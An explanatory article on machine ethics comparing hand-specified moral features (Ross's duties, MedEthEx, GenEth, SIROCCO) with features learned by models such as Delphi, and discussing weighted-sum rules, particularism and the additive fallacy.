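# Hand-specified and learned moral features in systems that make ethical judgments

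## What is a moral feature, and who or what chooses it?

Machine ethics is a field shared between computer science and philosophy that tries to build systems able to judge right and wrong. These systems range from small programs written for one kind of hospital dilemma to large language models that will answer a moral question about almost anything. A moral feature is a property of an act or situation that counts for or against it morally, such as harm, consent or a broken promise. Some systems use hand-specified features, which people name and define before the system judges any new case. Others use learned features, which are patterns that a trained model has come to represent and that no one defined for it. A system's verdict is its final judgment on one act or on a choice between two.

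### One case in four steps

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a system that advises health-care workers on a common problem. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment they have recommended, they must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. In the paper's first example, a patient refuses an antibiotic because a long-standing religious belief forbids him to take medicines. The antibiotic would almost certainly cure his infection, and without it he will probably die.

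Most people could give an opinion on this case without noticing that they took several steps to reach it. It helps to divide the judgment into four steps.

The first is naming the features that matter. Anderson and colleagues chose three for this dilemma: harm to the patient, benefit to the patient, and respect for the patient's autonomy. The list does not include the family's grief or the cost of the bed.

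Someone then has to judge how far each feature is present. MedEthEx takes a rating for each, from −2 to +2. For harm, −2 means that the action will probably cause severe harm that someone could have prevented, and accepting the refusal gets this rating. Autonomy takes more thought to rate. Anderson and colleagues count a decision as fully autonomous only if the patient understands his condition and the likely result of going untreated, is not forced into the decision by outside pressure or lack of money, and is not deciding because of pain, medication or a passing irrational fear. A refusal based on a lifelong religious conviction passes this test, but one based on a temporary fear of needles probably does not. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal rates +2. If the worker doubts that the refusal is fully autonomous, accepting it rates +1 and trying again to change his mind rates −1. Assigning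 the ratings therefore takes a good deal of moral judgment, before anyone weighs the features against each other.

A combination rule is the function that turns the features of a case into a verdict, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of features. Suppose the only features are harm and autonomy, and trying again would probably prevent the death, which rates +2 for harm. If the rule adds up the ratings, accepting the refusal scores 0 and trying again scores +1, so the worker should try again. If the rule counts autonomy double, accepting scores +2 and trying again scores 0, so the worker should accept the refusal. The ethicists whose judgments trained MedEthEx would accept it, because the patient made the decision autonomously and it concerns his own body.

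The last step, reaching a verdict, is not always automatic, because a rule can produce a tie or no answer. An advisory system may then hand the decision back to the person who asked. Anderson and colleagues give this as one reason to build advisory systems before machines that act by themselves.

The four steps are a way to analyze a judgment. A person or a neural network might not go through them in that order or keep them separate.

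### Why a list of duties does not settle a conflict

The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave the standard account of how an act can have several morally relevant features, none of which alone decides whether the act is right. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he introduced the term "prima facie duty" for a duty that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. More exactly, an act is a prima facie duty if it is of some kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it one's actual duty if it were not also of another morally significant kind. Ross apologised for the phrase because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, whereas he meant an objective fact about the situation.

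His list has seven entries:

- fidelity, or keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that comes with entering a conversation
- reparation for one's own past wrongs
- gratitude for services received
- justice, which for Ross means matching happiness to merit
- beneficence, or improving the condition of others
- self-improvement
- non-maleficence, or not injuring others

Ross did not claim that his list of duties was complete, and philosophers have disputed its length ever since. Ross himself argued that justice and self-improvement fall under a general duty to produce good, which leaves five duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* reports that David Phillips, a sympathetic reader, would drop non-maleficence as well. So even people who agree on nearly everything else disagree about which moral features to name.

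A harder problem arises when two duties conflict and you can fulfill only one. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend and on the way you come across an accident whose victims you could help. Ross thought you should help them and break the promise. But you still have a duty to keep the promise, so you would rightly feel some compunction about breaking it and would owe your friend something.

Ross's list of duties can't settle which one prevails in a conflict, because one feature of an act is enough to make it a prima facie duty, while whether it is an actual duty depends on its whole nature. He compared this with gravity, which gives a body a tendency to move a certain way, though its actual motion depends on every force acting on it. A physicist can add the forces, but Ross held that no principle takes us from the separate tendencies of an act to the conclusion that it is right on the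 whole. He likened that judgment to deciding how beautiful a poem is when some of its qualities are fine and others are not. After studying the situation, a person can reach a considered opinion, which Ross added "is never more" than that.

Ross gave some guidance on how to weigh duties. He held that non-maleficence is more stringent than beneficence, so we should not in general kill one person to keep another alive. He also held that promises outweigh small gains. If keeping a promise to one person would yield 1,000 units of good and breaking it would yield 1,001 for somebody else, Ross thought that we should keep the promise and that only a much greater disparity would justify breaking it. He gave no figure for that disparity and did not think there was one. In his scheme, the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. This outlines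 a rule for combining duties but leaves most of the weights unspecified, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Ross denied that any general rules exist for comparing the stringency of duties.

Critics have objected to this gap for decades. The American philosopher John Rawls called such a view "half a conception", because rational discussion stops where the weighing starts. Anderson and colleagues have the more practical worry that a person free to settle conflicts by intuition can rationalise almost anything by declaring the convenient duty the weightiest. Ross had pointed out that his main opponents, who held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, face the same problem. When they must choose between, say, more knowledge and more pleasure, they too have only an opinion about which good is greater. This is a fair reply to a rival philosopher, but it is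 not much help to a programmer, who has to put something into the third step or the program will not run.

Detecting a feature can be as hard as weighing it, even when the feature is as plain as a promise. W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, one of Ross's critics in the 1930s, imagined a rich miser who poses as a pauper and so gets a kind man to promise him $100. Ross answered that once the man learns the truth, he has no promise to keep, because the two had talked under an implied contract to tell the truth and the miser broke it. This answer is plausible, but it depends on an argument about implied contracts. A program that checked only whether someone had said "I promise" would get this case wrong at the second step, detection, before any weighing began.

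### Top-down and bottom-up

Machine ethics standardly divides designs into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 systems, traces this division to *Artificial Morality*, a 2005 paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen did most to spread it. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, defines a top-down design as one in which an ethical theory governs how the whole system evaluates an action. The theory might be utilitarianism, the golden rule, or Isaac Asimov's three laws for his fictional robots. A bottom-up design starts with no such theory and relies on learning, development or simulated evolution to make the system sensitive to moral considerations. A hybrid design combines the two approaches.

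Both routes had known difficulties from the start. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, observe that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and that an act's consequences continue without limit, so no computer could finish adding them up. A system built on fixed constraints would behave inoffensively only in situations its designers had foreseen. On the bottom-up side, Wallach thought learning and evolution would be slow, and it was unclear what goal a self-organising system should have. He thought future breakthroughs would have to settle whether the approach could work at all.

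The breakthrough came in learning from text, while Wallach was mostly thinking of artificial life forms and robots that might go through a moral education. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues use "bottom-up" for Delphi, a language model they trained on 1.7 million human judgments of everyday situations. One reason they give for this approach is that a top-down designer has to decide which principles deserve consideration at all, but a designer who trains on many people's judgments can keep more of their own values out of the system. They concede that some of the designer's values remain. Somebody still picks the situations and recruits the judges, and these choices are harder to see than a choice of principles. Delphi's judges were mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

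The labels "top-down" and "bottom-up" can mislead because they describe whole systems, while people can specify one step by hand and leave the next to learning. JEREMY, an earlier program by Anderson and colleagues named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, uses no learning. Its users estimate how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person it affects (from 2 down to −2) and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies each pair of numbers, adds up the products, and recommends the action with the highest total. People chose the features and wrote the rule, and people also detect the features in each case. MedEthEx also uses features that people chose, in this case duties, but it gets its rule by machine learning from cases that ethicists have already decided, so neither label describes the whole system.

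| System | Naming the features | Detecting them | Combining them | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx | Ethicists choose three duties | A person rates each duty, guided by the program's questions | Learned from cases that ethicists have judged | Accept the refusal, or try again |
| Delphi | Learned from labelled text | Learned from the same text | Learned from the same text | A yes or no, or a short phrase such as "it's wrong" |
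| General language model | Learned, mostly from predicting text; a user may also name some in the prompt | Learned | Learned, though a prompt may ask for a particular rule | Free text, which later training by the developer also shapes |

"Learned" appears three times in the rows for Delphi and the general model, but neither system need have three separate parts. Training adjusts the whole network at once so that its output comes closer to the examples. No one specifies that the network should find harm first and then weigh it, and it may not work that way. With the general model, a user can also write "consider only harm and consent" in the prompt. This puts hand-specified features into the instructions, but the model's answer may not depend on those two features alone.

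### What a network holds inside

The features in MedEthEx are easy to locate because someone entered their values, such as the −2 for harm, into the case. A neural network has no such entries to look up.

A language model splits its input into pieces, each a word or part of a word, and turns each piece into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then recalculates these lists, using the lists for other pieces of the text. A hidden state is the list for one piece at one layer. In a large model, that list contains thousands of numbers, and none of them is guaranteed to represent something a person could name.

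In the minimal sense, a network represents a property if its hidden states differ in some regular way depending on whether the input has that property. A stricter definition also requires the later layers to use this difference, so that altering it would alter the answer. A network can meet the first standard without meeting the second, just as a hospital file can record a patient's religion without any doctor consulting it.

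Outputs alone reveal little about which features a system uses, as two of Delphi's answers show. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi judges killing a bear to save a child okay and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The inputs differ by one word, so the network's hidden states must carry the difference between "save" and "please" through to the verdict. They may contain a pattern that tracks rescue from danger, which would clearly be a moral feature. Or "save" may simply have appeared more often beside approving labels in the training data. Both explanations fit the two answers equally well, and they predict different answers only in cases where someone is saved and the act is still wrong.

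Hand-specified and learned features differ in what they let a system represent, how they fail in situations the system was not built for, and whether anyone can tell which features it uses. The three duties in MedEthEx allow 18 possible cases of its dilemma, so two patients with the same ratings get the same advice however much else differs between them, while a language model can in principle respond to anything the text mentions. In unfamiliar situations, a hand-specified system fails when the feature that matters is missing from its list, and a learned system fails when a pattern it learned stops matching the property it used to go with. Anyone with the list can read which features a hand-specified system uses. With a large model, researchers have to infer the features from its choices or search its hidden states for them, using tools such as linear probes, which are simple classifiers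 trained to read a property from those states, and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each state as a weighted sum of a few learned vectors.

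## How does a system with hand-chosen duties reach a verdict?

People make most of the moral judgments before a program with hand-chosen duties runs. They choose the duties and rate how well each possible action meets them, and ethicists answer sample cases to train the program. The program adds the rule for combining these ratings into a verdict. MedEthEx and its successor GenEth both learn that rule from the ethicists' answers, in a form short enough to print.

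### From a patient's refusal to advice

MedEthEx takes its duties from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), in which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress list four principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, respect for patient autonomy and justice. Justice plays no part in the refused-treatment dilemma, so only the first three apply. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* presents a later medical program that uses the same four principles. It calls them a practical choice because clinical ethicists can't spend every working day debating which moral theory is true, and because the principles are common to many types of case and translate easily into machine-readable values.

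A health-care worker answers MedEthEx's questions about the patient, and the program converts the answers into ratings, so the worker doesn't need to think in numbers. If the worker accepts the patient's refusal, harm and benefit can each rate 0, −1 or −2, depending on how badly the patient will suffer as a result and how much good he will miss. Autonomy rates +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if that is in doubt. Together, these ratings allow 18 possible cases.

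Ethicists supplied the answers to a few of these cases for training, and MedEthEx used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces explicit logical rules, to find a rule that fits them. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes the program as learning a relation called "supersedes", where one action supersedes another if it is preferable. The program starts with a rule under which any action supersedes any other, then adds conditions until the rule gives the ethicists' answer in every training case and never gives the opposite answer.

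The finished rule is short. The worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do the patient any harm or cost him a large benefit. Let H, B and A stand for the harm, benefit and autonomy ratings of accepting the refusal. Then:

**Try again if A = +1 and (H ≤ −1 or B = −2). Otherwise accept.**

The table shows the rule applied to four patients. The first is the religious patient from the 2006 paper, and the other three are invented examples.

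| Patient | H | B | A | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of a lifelong religious belief | −2 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| Refuses the same antibiotic because of a passing fear of needles | −2 | −2 | +1 | Try again |
| Refuses pills that would slightly ease a cold, after hearing a false rumor about them | 0 | −1 | +1 | Accept |
| Refuses safe surgery that would restore his sight, while depressed | 0 | −2 | +1 | Try again |

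MedEthEx reaches its verdicts using thresholds. Dyoub and colleagues write that it computes a weighted sum of its duties, but its rule contains no weights, and its designers had proved that fixed weights could not work. When a refusal is fully autonomous, the advice is to accept it in all nine cases, however severe the harm. When the patient's autonomy is in doubt, the advice is to try again in seven cases out of nine. So for the two patients who refuse the antibiotic, both facing death, the advice is opposite because their autonomy scores differ by one point. A person determines that score by answering questions about the patient, which is probably the hardest moral judgment in the procedure.

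### Turning a dilemma into numbers

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that helps ethicists build such a rule for any dilemma with two possible actions. Unlike MedEthEx, which came with its duties in place, the program starts with no duties and acquires them from the ethicist as cases arrive.

In GenEth, a feature is an integer that records how far something morally relevant, such as harm, is present in or absent from an action. Each feature has a duty to either minimize or maximize it. GenEth represents an action as a row of integers, one for each duty. A positive integer means the action satisfies the duty, and a negative one means the action violates it. To compare two actions, GenEth subtracts the worse action's row from the better one's. Each difference, called a duty differential, is how much more or less the better action satisfies that duty than the worse one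 does. A case is a row of these differentials.

The paper's worked example is a car that can take control from its driver when the driver is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something. The ethicist names five features, each with a duty to maximize it: preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. The rows below follow this order.

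| Situation | Take control | Leave the driver alone | Better action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| The driver weaves in and out of the lane on an open road | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| The driver speeds to get a passenger to a hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
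| The driver, alone, brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| The driver goes far over the speed limit with no apparent excuse | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| The driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

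GenEth calls its combination rule a principle. A principle is a list of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative is a set of minimum differentials joined by "and". Logicians call this structure disjunctive normal form. If Δ stands for a differential, one alternative might be "Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1". An action is preferable to its rival if it meets every minimum in at least one alternative. This structure is useful in practice because a reader can see which alternative an action met.

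### How the rule grows

For every case an ethicist enters, GenEth also creates the reverse case by switching the two actions, which flips every sign. The principle must cover all the original cases and none of the reversed ones. The search starts with each minimum at its lowest value, so that every case passes, and raises the minimums until no reversed case passes.

The first case is the driver who moves into a clear lane. The system uses only three features at this point, so the case is (0, 0, 2) and its reverse is (0, 0, −2). Raising the minimum for autonomy from −2 to −1 excludes the reverse, and the whole principle is now Δautonomy ≥ −1. A car with this principle would never take over, because taking over always lowers autonomy by two points in these examples.

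The weaving driver breaks that rule. Here the ethicist wants the car to take control despite the loss of autonomy, so GenEth adds a second way to qualify, Δlane ≥ 1. It also has to tighten the original alternative, which would otherwise still favor leaving the weaving driver alone. The principle becomes:

(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

The trip to the hospital introduces two new features, speed and imminent harm, but the principle doesn't change because it already gives the right answer. The hay bale case needs a wider scale for harm, because the ethicist rates the danger from the vehicle behind at −2 and earlier ratings ran only from −1 to +1. The existing principle would also leave this driver in control, so GenEth adds a condition that an action must not be four points worse on harm prevention. It then adds another alternative, Δcollision ≥ 1, to cover taking control.

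After all six cases, the principle has five alternatives. An action is preferable to its rival if any one of these lines is true:

- Δlane ≥ 1
- Δcollision prevention ≥ 1
- Δharm prevention ≥ 1
- Δspeed limit ≥ 1 and Δharm prevention ≥ −1
- Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δspeed limit ≥ −1 and Δharm prevention ≥ −1

Under the fourth line, the car should take control from the driver with no excuse, because doing so gains four points on the speed limit and loses nothing on harm prevention. Taking control from the driver on the way to the hospital fails, because it gains two points on the speed limit but loses two on harm prevention. Leaving that driver alone passes on the third line. The program found a rule to the effect of "stop speeding unless a life may depend on it", which the ethicist never wrote.

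The principle would still get all six cases right if we replaced the fourth line with Δspeed limit ≥ 3 and relaxed the speed condition in the fifth from −1 to −3. But suppose a driver is mildly over the limit with no excuse, and this rates −1 for speed, as the hospital trip does. The car takes control under the printed principle but leaves the driver alone under the altered one. The ethicist's six answers don't settle which principle is better, and the program produced the printed one because of the way it searches. Anderson and Anderson accept that six cases cover only part of what a driving system would need, and they expect more cases to refine the principle.

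### When identical cases get different answers

GenEth is most useful when an ethicist seems to contradict herself. If it had only the first three features (collisions, lanes and autonomy), the hospital trip and the inexcusable speeding would have the same ratings, (0, 0, −1) for taking control and (0, 0, 1) for leaving the driver alone. But the ethicist wants the car to stop the inexcusable speeder and not the driver going to the hospital, and no rule that uses only those ratings can give both answers.

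GenEth can detect this clash automatically. Anderson and Anderson argue that the same act can't be right in one case and wrong in another that is morally identical, so if both of the ethicist's answers are correct, the cases must differ in a way the ratings don't capture. The difference may be one of kind, which requires a new feature. Here that feature could be imminent harm, since only one of the cars has a sick passenger. Or the difference may be one of degree, which requires a wider scale. One driver is speeding and the other is speeding a great deal, so the ethicist could rate the first −1 and the second −2.

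The program can only report that something is missing, and the ethicist has to say what it is. This is good discipline, because she can't treat two cases differently without naming the difference. But it isn't a strong check on her honesty, because a person who wants to keep a convenient answer can usually find some feature that sets the case apart, and GenEth can't distinguish a real moral difference from an excuse.

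The program also cannot check the ratings. In the driving example, failing to stop for a pedestrian rates −1 for preventing imminent harm, while leaving the lone driver to brake for the hay bale rates −2. It is hard to see why the driver's risk of a rear-end collision should count as the more serious violation. The six verdicts still match what the ethicist wanted, so nothing in training would prompt anyone to recheck the ratings.

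Anderson and Anderson also leave time and probability out of the principle. They regard these as "meta-features", which affect a feature's value without being features themselves, and assign them to whatever part of the system estimates those values. This keeps the principle simpler, but the estimating part then has to turn a 10% chance of a fatal crash into a whole number.

People supply the features, the rating of each action and the correct answer to each training case. From these, GenEth infers whether a duty is to minimize or maximize its feature, by checking whether the feature is present in the better action or the worse one. It also extends the scales as new ratings come in, and learns the minimums that make up the principle. Only these minimums form a combination rule, and "learning" in such systems mainly refers to learning that rule.

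Other researchers have changed who supplies the answers. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a 2025 survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues, describes a 2020 project in which Edmond Awad and colleagues had members of the public judge short dilemmas and used inductive logic programming to extract rules from their responses. Dyoub and colleagues built a similar learner for customer-service chatbots, in which a trainer supplies facts and an ethical evaluation of them. They argue that companies' codes of conduct are too abstract to apply directly, and that experts could never write detailed rules for every situation. In both projects, people still judge cases and the program generalizes from them.

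### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson devised an Ethical Turing Test, as they call it, to evaluate their principles. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. An ethicist and the system consider the same dilemmas, and the system does well if it usually chooses the same action as the ethicist.

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the system's. On each question, a majority of the ethicists chose the same answer as the system.

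This result is weaker than it looks for several reasons. About 60% of the questions were training cases, which the program's principles were built to fit. One of the five ethicists was a member of the project and agreed with the system on all 28 questions. The other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21 questions, an average of 85%. Since each dilemma offers two actions, guessing would match about half of the answers.

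Agreement on new questions matters most, but the paper doesn't report it separately. Even if all 17 disagreements were on the 11 or so questions outside the training set, the ethicists would have agreed with the system about 69% of the time on those questions. The true figure could be much higher. The results on the training questions are still useful because they show that other ethicists mostly accepted the answers the project's ethicist gave.

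The most contested domain was treatment refusal, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for. Anderson and Anderson respond that this choice is ethically sensitive and that people would be less likely to hand it to an autonomous system. They also hold that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree. That policy is sensible, but it means the test mostly covers questions the designers expected to be uncontroversial.

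They also suggest that agreement would improve if the questions stated the relevant ethical features more pointedly, and it probably would. But if a question points out the right features, the ethicist no longer has to do the first two steps of the judgment herself, and her answer can't show whether the program's list omits something she would have noticed. The test supports the fairly narrow claim that ethicists who read a short description usually choose the same action as a rule that has been given suitable ratings. Nobody tested whether ordinary users would produce those ratings, or whether a car could.

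There is no accepted standard for judging this test. Zhong and colleagues found that machine ethics has no common metric, that many researchers make up their own criteria, and that some don't evaluate their systems at all. Asking four outside ethicists was a real effort compared with these practices.

### Retrieval without a verdict

Computer scientist Bruce McLaren thought that a program should stop before the verdict. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (McLaren and Ashley, 1999) introduced a system for engineering ethics that finds past cases and the professional codes that apply to them. Its material came from the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, which had published its analyses of hundreds of cases. A user describes a new case in a restricted language that sets out who did what and in what order. SIROCCO matches this description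 against its stored cases and returns a list of codes and precedents that may be relevant. Zhong and colleagues report that it fell short of a human reasoner but retrieved codes and cases much more accurately than most methods of its day. It doesn't rate duties or have a rule for weighing them, so the engineer has to decide. McLaren left the decision to people because, as he argues in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, ethical principles are too abstract to apply by formal deduction, and philosophers have never agreed on which theory is best. GenEth avoids the second problem because it requires agreement on cases instead of theories. It addresses the first by having people translate each situation into numbers before any deduction begins.

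### Chosen duties in recent systems

Language models can now do some of that translation. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) builds on SIROCCO to help professional ethics committees, and it replaces SIROCCO's restricted language with ordinary text. People still choose the nine types of component that the system looks for, which include roles, principles, obligations, actions and constraints. A language model extracts examples of each type from the case, using formal definitions that limit what can count as one.

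The paper's example is a case about an engineer who uses AI for design work without being competent to check it. The model extracted 18 principles, such as the duty to put public safety first, and 18 obligations, such as verifying designs that an AI has produced. The system then identified two conflicts between obligations, including one between delivering on time and validating the work. A user reviewed the results at every stage and corrected several definitions. This analysis is much more detailed than three duties on a five-point scale, and the system does much of the work of finding the relevant principles and obligations. However, the engineers' board had already decided this case, and the paper doesn't measure how often the extraction is right.

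Duties also appear in agents that act rather than only advise. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes agents that learn a task by trial and error, while a separate component infers moral obligations from explicit reasons and keeps the agent's behavior within them. The paper starts from the premise that there is no widely accepted ethical theory that a designer could simply build in. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) deals with agents that have conflicting obligations and may need to refuse an instruction, reinterpret it or carry it out more safely. Their moral reasoning runs while they are working, whereas MedEthEx and GenEth compare two finished options.

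The usual argument for keeping duties explicit is that someone can trace a decision afterward. GenEth can cite both the clause of the principle that an action satisfied and the training cases behind that clause. *ApplE* (2025), which presents a hand-built formal vocabulary for applied ethics, makes the same case against relying on machine learning alone, because if a model treats two nearly identical trolley problems differently, its users can't easily find out where the reasoning diverged. Traceability is an advantage, but the trace goes back only as far as the ratings. It can show that a refusal was rated +1 for autonomy, but someone still has to ask the health-care worker why.

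*Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) uses Ross's own list of duties to test systems whose features nobody chose by hand, rather than to produce verdicts. It examines whether AI models that learn from people's choices pick up the values behind those choices or only surface preferences. To get a set of values to test, it rewords Ross's duties for AI agents, so that reparation becomes "An Agent should correct past errors". The final dataset leaves out gratitude.

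## What can a fixed list of features express, and how does it fail on new cases?

A system with a fixed list of features must treat two cases alike whenever their ratings match. The rule that combines the ratings limits the system further, because each kind of rule can express only some trade-offs between duties. The simplest is a weighted sum, which multiplies each rating by a fixed weight, adds the products and picks the act with the higher total. Anderson and Anderson rejected it for MedEthEx partly because they had proved that fixed weights could not capture how the system's duties interact. Three patients' cases are enough to show why, and how much the result depends on how the ethicists scored autonomy.

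### Why no set of weights fits MedEthEx

Each differential is the rating for trying again minus the rating for accepting the refusal. Trying again rates −1 for autonomy. Accepting rates +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if that is in doubt, so the autonomy differential is −3 or −2. For non-maleficence and beneficence, the two acts have opposite ratings. If accepting rates −2 for non-maleficence, for example, trying again rates +2 and the differential is 4. The weights on autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence are a, n and b. The worker should try again when the weighted sum of the differentials is above zero.

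| Patient | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | MedEthEx's advice | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds | −3 | 4 | 4 | Accept | −3a + 4n + 4b < 0 |
| Refuses the same antibiotic from a passing fear of needles | −2 | 4 | 4 | Try again | −2a + 4n + 4b > 0 |
| Has the same fear, but a milder illness | −2 | 2 | 2 | Try again | −2a + 2n + 2b > 0 |

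The first two patients differ only in autonomy. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives a > 0, as expected, since respect for autonomy should count in an act's favor.

The inequality for the patient with the milder illness simplifies to n + b > a, so 4n + 4b must be more than 4a. But the religious patient's inequality requires 4n + 4b to be less than 3a. Both can be true only if 4a is less than 3a, which makes a negative. Since a must also be positive, no weights satisfy all the inequalities.

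MedEthEx will give up two points of autonomy to gain two points on each of the other duties, but it won't give up three to gain four on each. A weighted sum can't reproduce this pattern, because doubling every differential doubles the total and leaves the verdict unchanged. If the sum favors the first trade, it must also favor giving up four points of autonomy to gain four on each of the other duties, and giving up only three for the same gain yields an even higher total.

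The proof assumes that the total starts from zero. Suppose instead that it starts at 1.75 in favor of trying again, with a = 1, n = 0.15 and b = 0.1. The totals for the three patients are then −0.25, 0.75 and 0.25, which all give the right advice. The same values reproduce MedEthEx's advice in all 18 of its possible cases.

The head start could represent a presumption that a worker should question a refusal before accepting it, or it could just correct the scoring scale. If the ethicists had scored autonomy so that the differential was −5 for a fully autonomous refusal and −1 for a doubtful one, weights of 5, 3 and 2 would fit all 18 cases without a head start. They actually gave the two kinds of refusal similar scores but treated them very differently in their answers. The proof is correct for those scores, but it doesn't show that the duties can't be weighed against each other.

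GenEth's driving example doesn't need thresholds either. Weights of 1 for preventing a collision, 2 for staying in lane, 1 for autonomy, 1 for the speed limit and 2 for preventing harm give the ethicist's answer in all six cases. Anderson and Anderson also prefer logical rules because people can trace the answers. That reason still holds, though five weights aren't hard to read.

### What minimum differentials can express

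An act that meets a minimum differential in a GenEth principle will still meet it if the act satisfies a duty better. Satisfying a duty better can therefore never count against an act in GenEth.

GenEth can express every preference between rows of differentials in which satisfying a duty more never counts against an act, and it can express no others. For any such preference, each row that ought to win can become one alternative, with the row's numbers as the minimums. Every winning row then meets its own minimums, and any other row that meets them is at least as good on every duty, so it ought to win too.

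That large family includes every weighted sum with positive weights. It also includes preferences that shift with the stakes, such as refusing to give up a little privacy for a little safety but being willing to give up a lot of privacy for a large gain in safety.

However, subtracting the ratings discards information before any minimum applies. For preventing harm, an act rated −1 with a rival rated −2 has the same differential as an act rated +2 with a rival rated +1. GenEth therefore can't express a flat ban on acts rated −2. Subtraction also removes any circumstance that both acts share, because its differential is zero. If the patient is a child, for example, her age is the same whether or not the doctor treats her, so it never appears in the row. The ethicist has to allow for it when rating the duties.

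### Features that change direction

Some philosophers hold that a feature that counts in favor of an act in one case can be irrelevant, or count against it, in another. This view is called holism about reasons, and its best-known defender is Jonathan Dancy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy first illustrates it with reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, you normally have a reason to believe it is red. But if you know that a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue, and no longer any reason, even an outweighed one, to believe it is red.

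Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. Wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that is no reason to do it. A promise normally gives you a reason to do what you promised, but if you promise not to keep your next three promises, it is hard to say what reason you have. If Dancy is right, Ross was wrong to think that each of his duties always counts in the same direction, and GenEth's design contains the same mistake.

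The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses a joke to distinguish ways that context can affect a reason. If the audience will enjoy the joke, that enables its humor to be a reason for telling it. A gloomy mood that needs lifting makes that reason stronger. If the joke is offensive, this may defeat the reason, so that the humor counts for nothing.

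GenEth would have trouble with the torturer because his occupation is the same whichever act you choose, so it doesn't affect the difference between the acts' ratings. Suppose the only duty is consideration, and wiping a man's brow rates +1 while leaving it rates −1. The differential is 2 whether the man is a torturer or an exhausted nurse. An ethicist who wants different answers can rate the torturer's case 0 for consideration, or add a feature that differs between the acts, such as "helps someone carry on doing wrong". Either way, GenEth gets the right answer without ever counting consideration against an act, because the ethicist has accounted for that reversal before the rule runs.

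A verdict can also reverse without any feature switching between counting for and against the act. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) describes someone who learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong, then learns that breaking the promise saved a life and judges it right. When they learn that many more people died as a result, they judge it wrong again. Ross could easily explain this. The broken promise counts against the act throughout, but the life saved outweighs it, and the deaths then outweigh the life saved. Support for holism has to come from cases like the drug, where the original reason no longer holds.

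### The additive fallacy

Weighted sums face a different objection, which applies even if every feature keeps its direction. It comes from a debate about whether killing is worse than letting die. The American philosopher James Rachels compared two men who each want a child dead. Smith drowns the child. Jones plans to do the same, but his intended victim drowns by accident while he watches. Rachels thought Smith's behavior no worse than Jones's and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

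Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to drawing the general conclusion from this pair of cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, Rachels must assume that if a feature matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that feature. This in turn assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each feature.

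In other pairs, killing looks far worse than letting die. Someone who won't risk her own life to pull a stranger from a river seems much less guilty than someone who pushes a stranger in to save herself. If a single pair could settle whether killing is worse, the two pairs together would prove both that it is and that it isn't. Kagan also asked why the features' contributions should be added rather than multiplied or combined in some other way. If they multiply, a feature can matter a great deal in one case and not at all in another where some other factor is zero.

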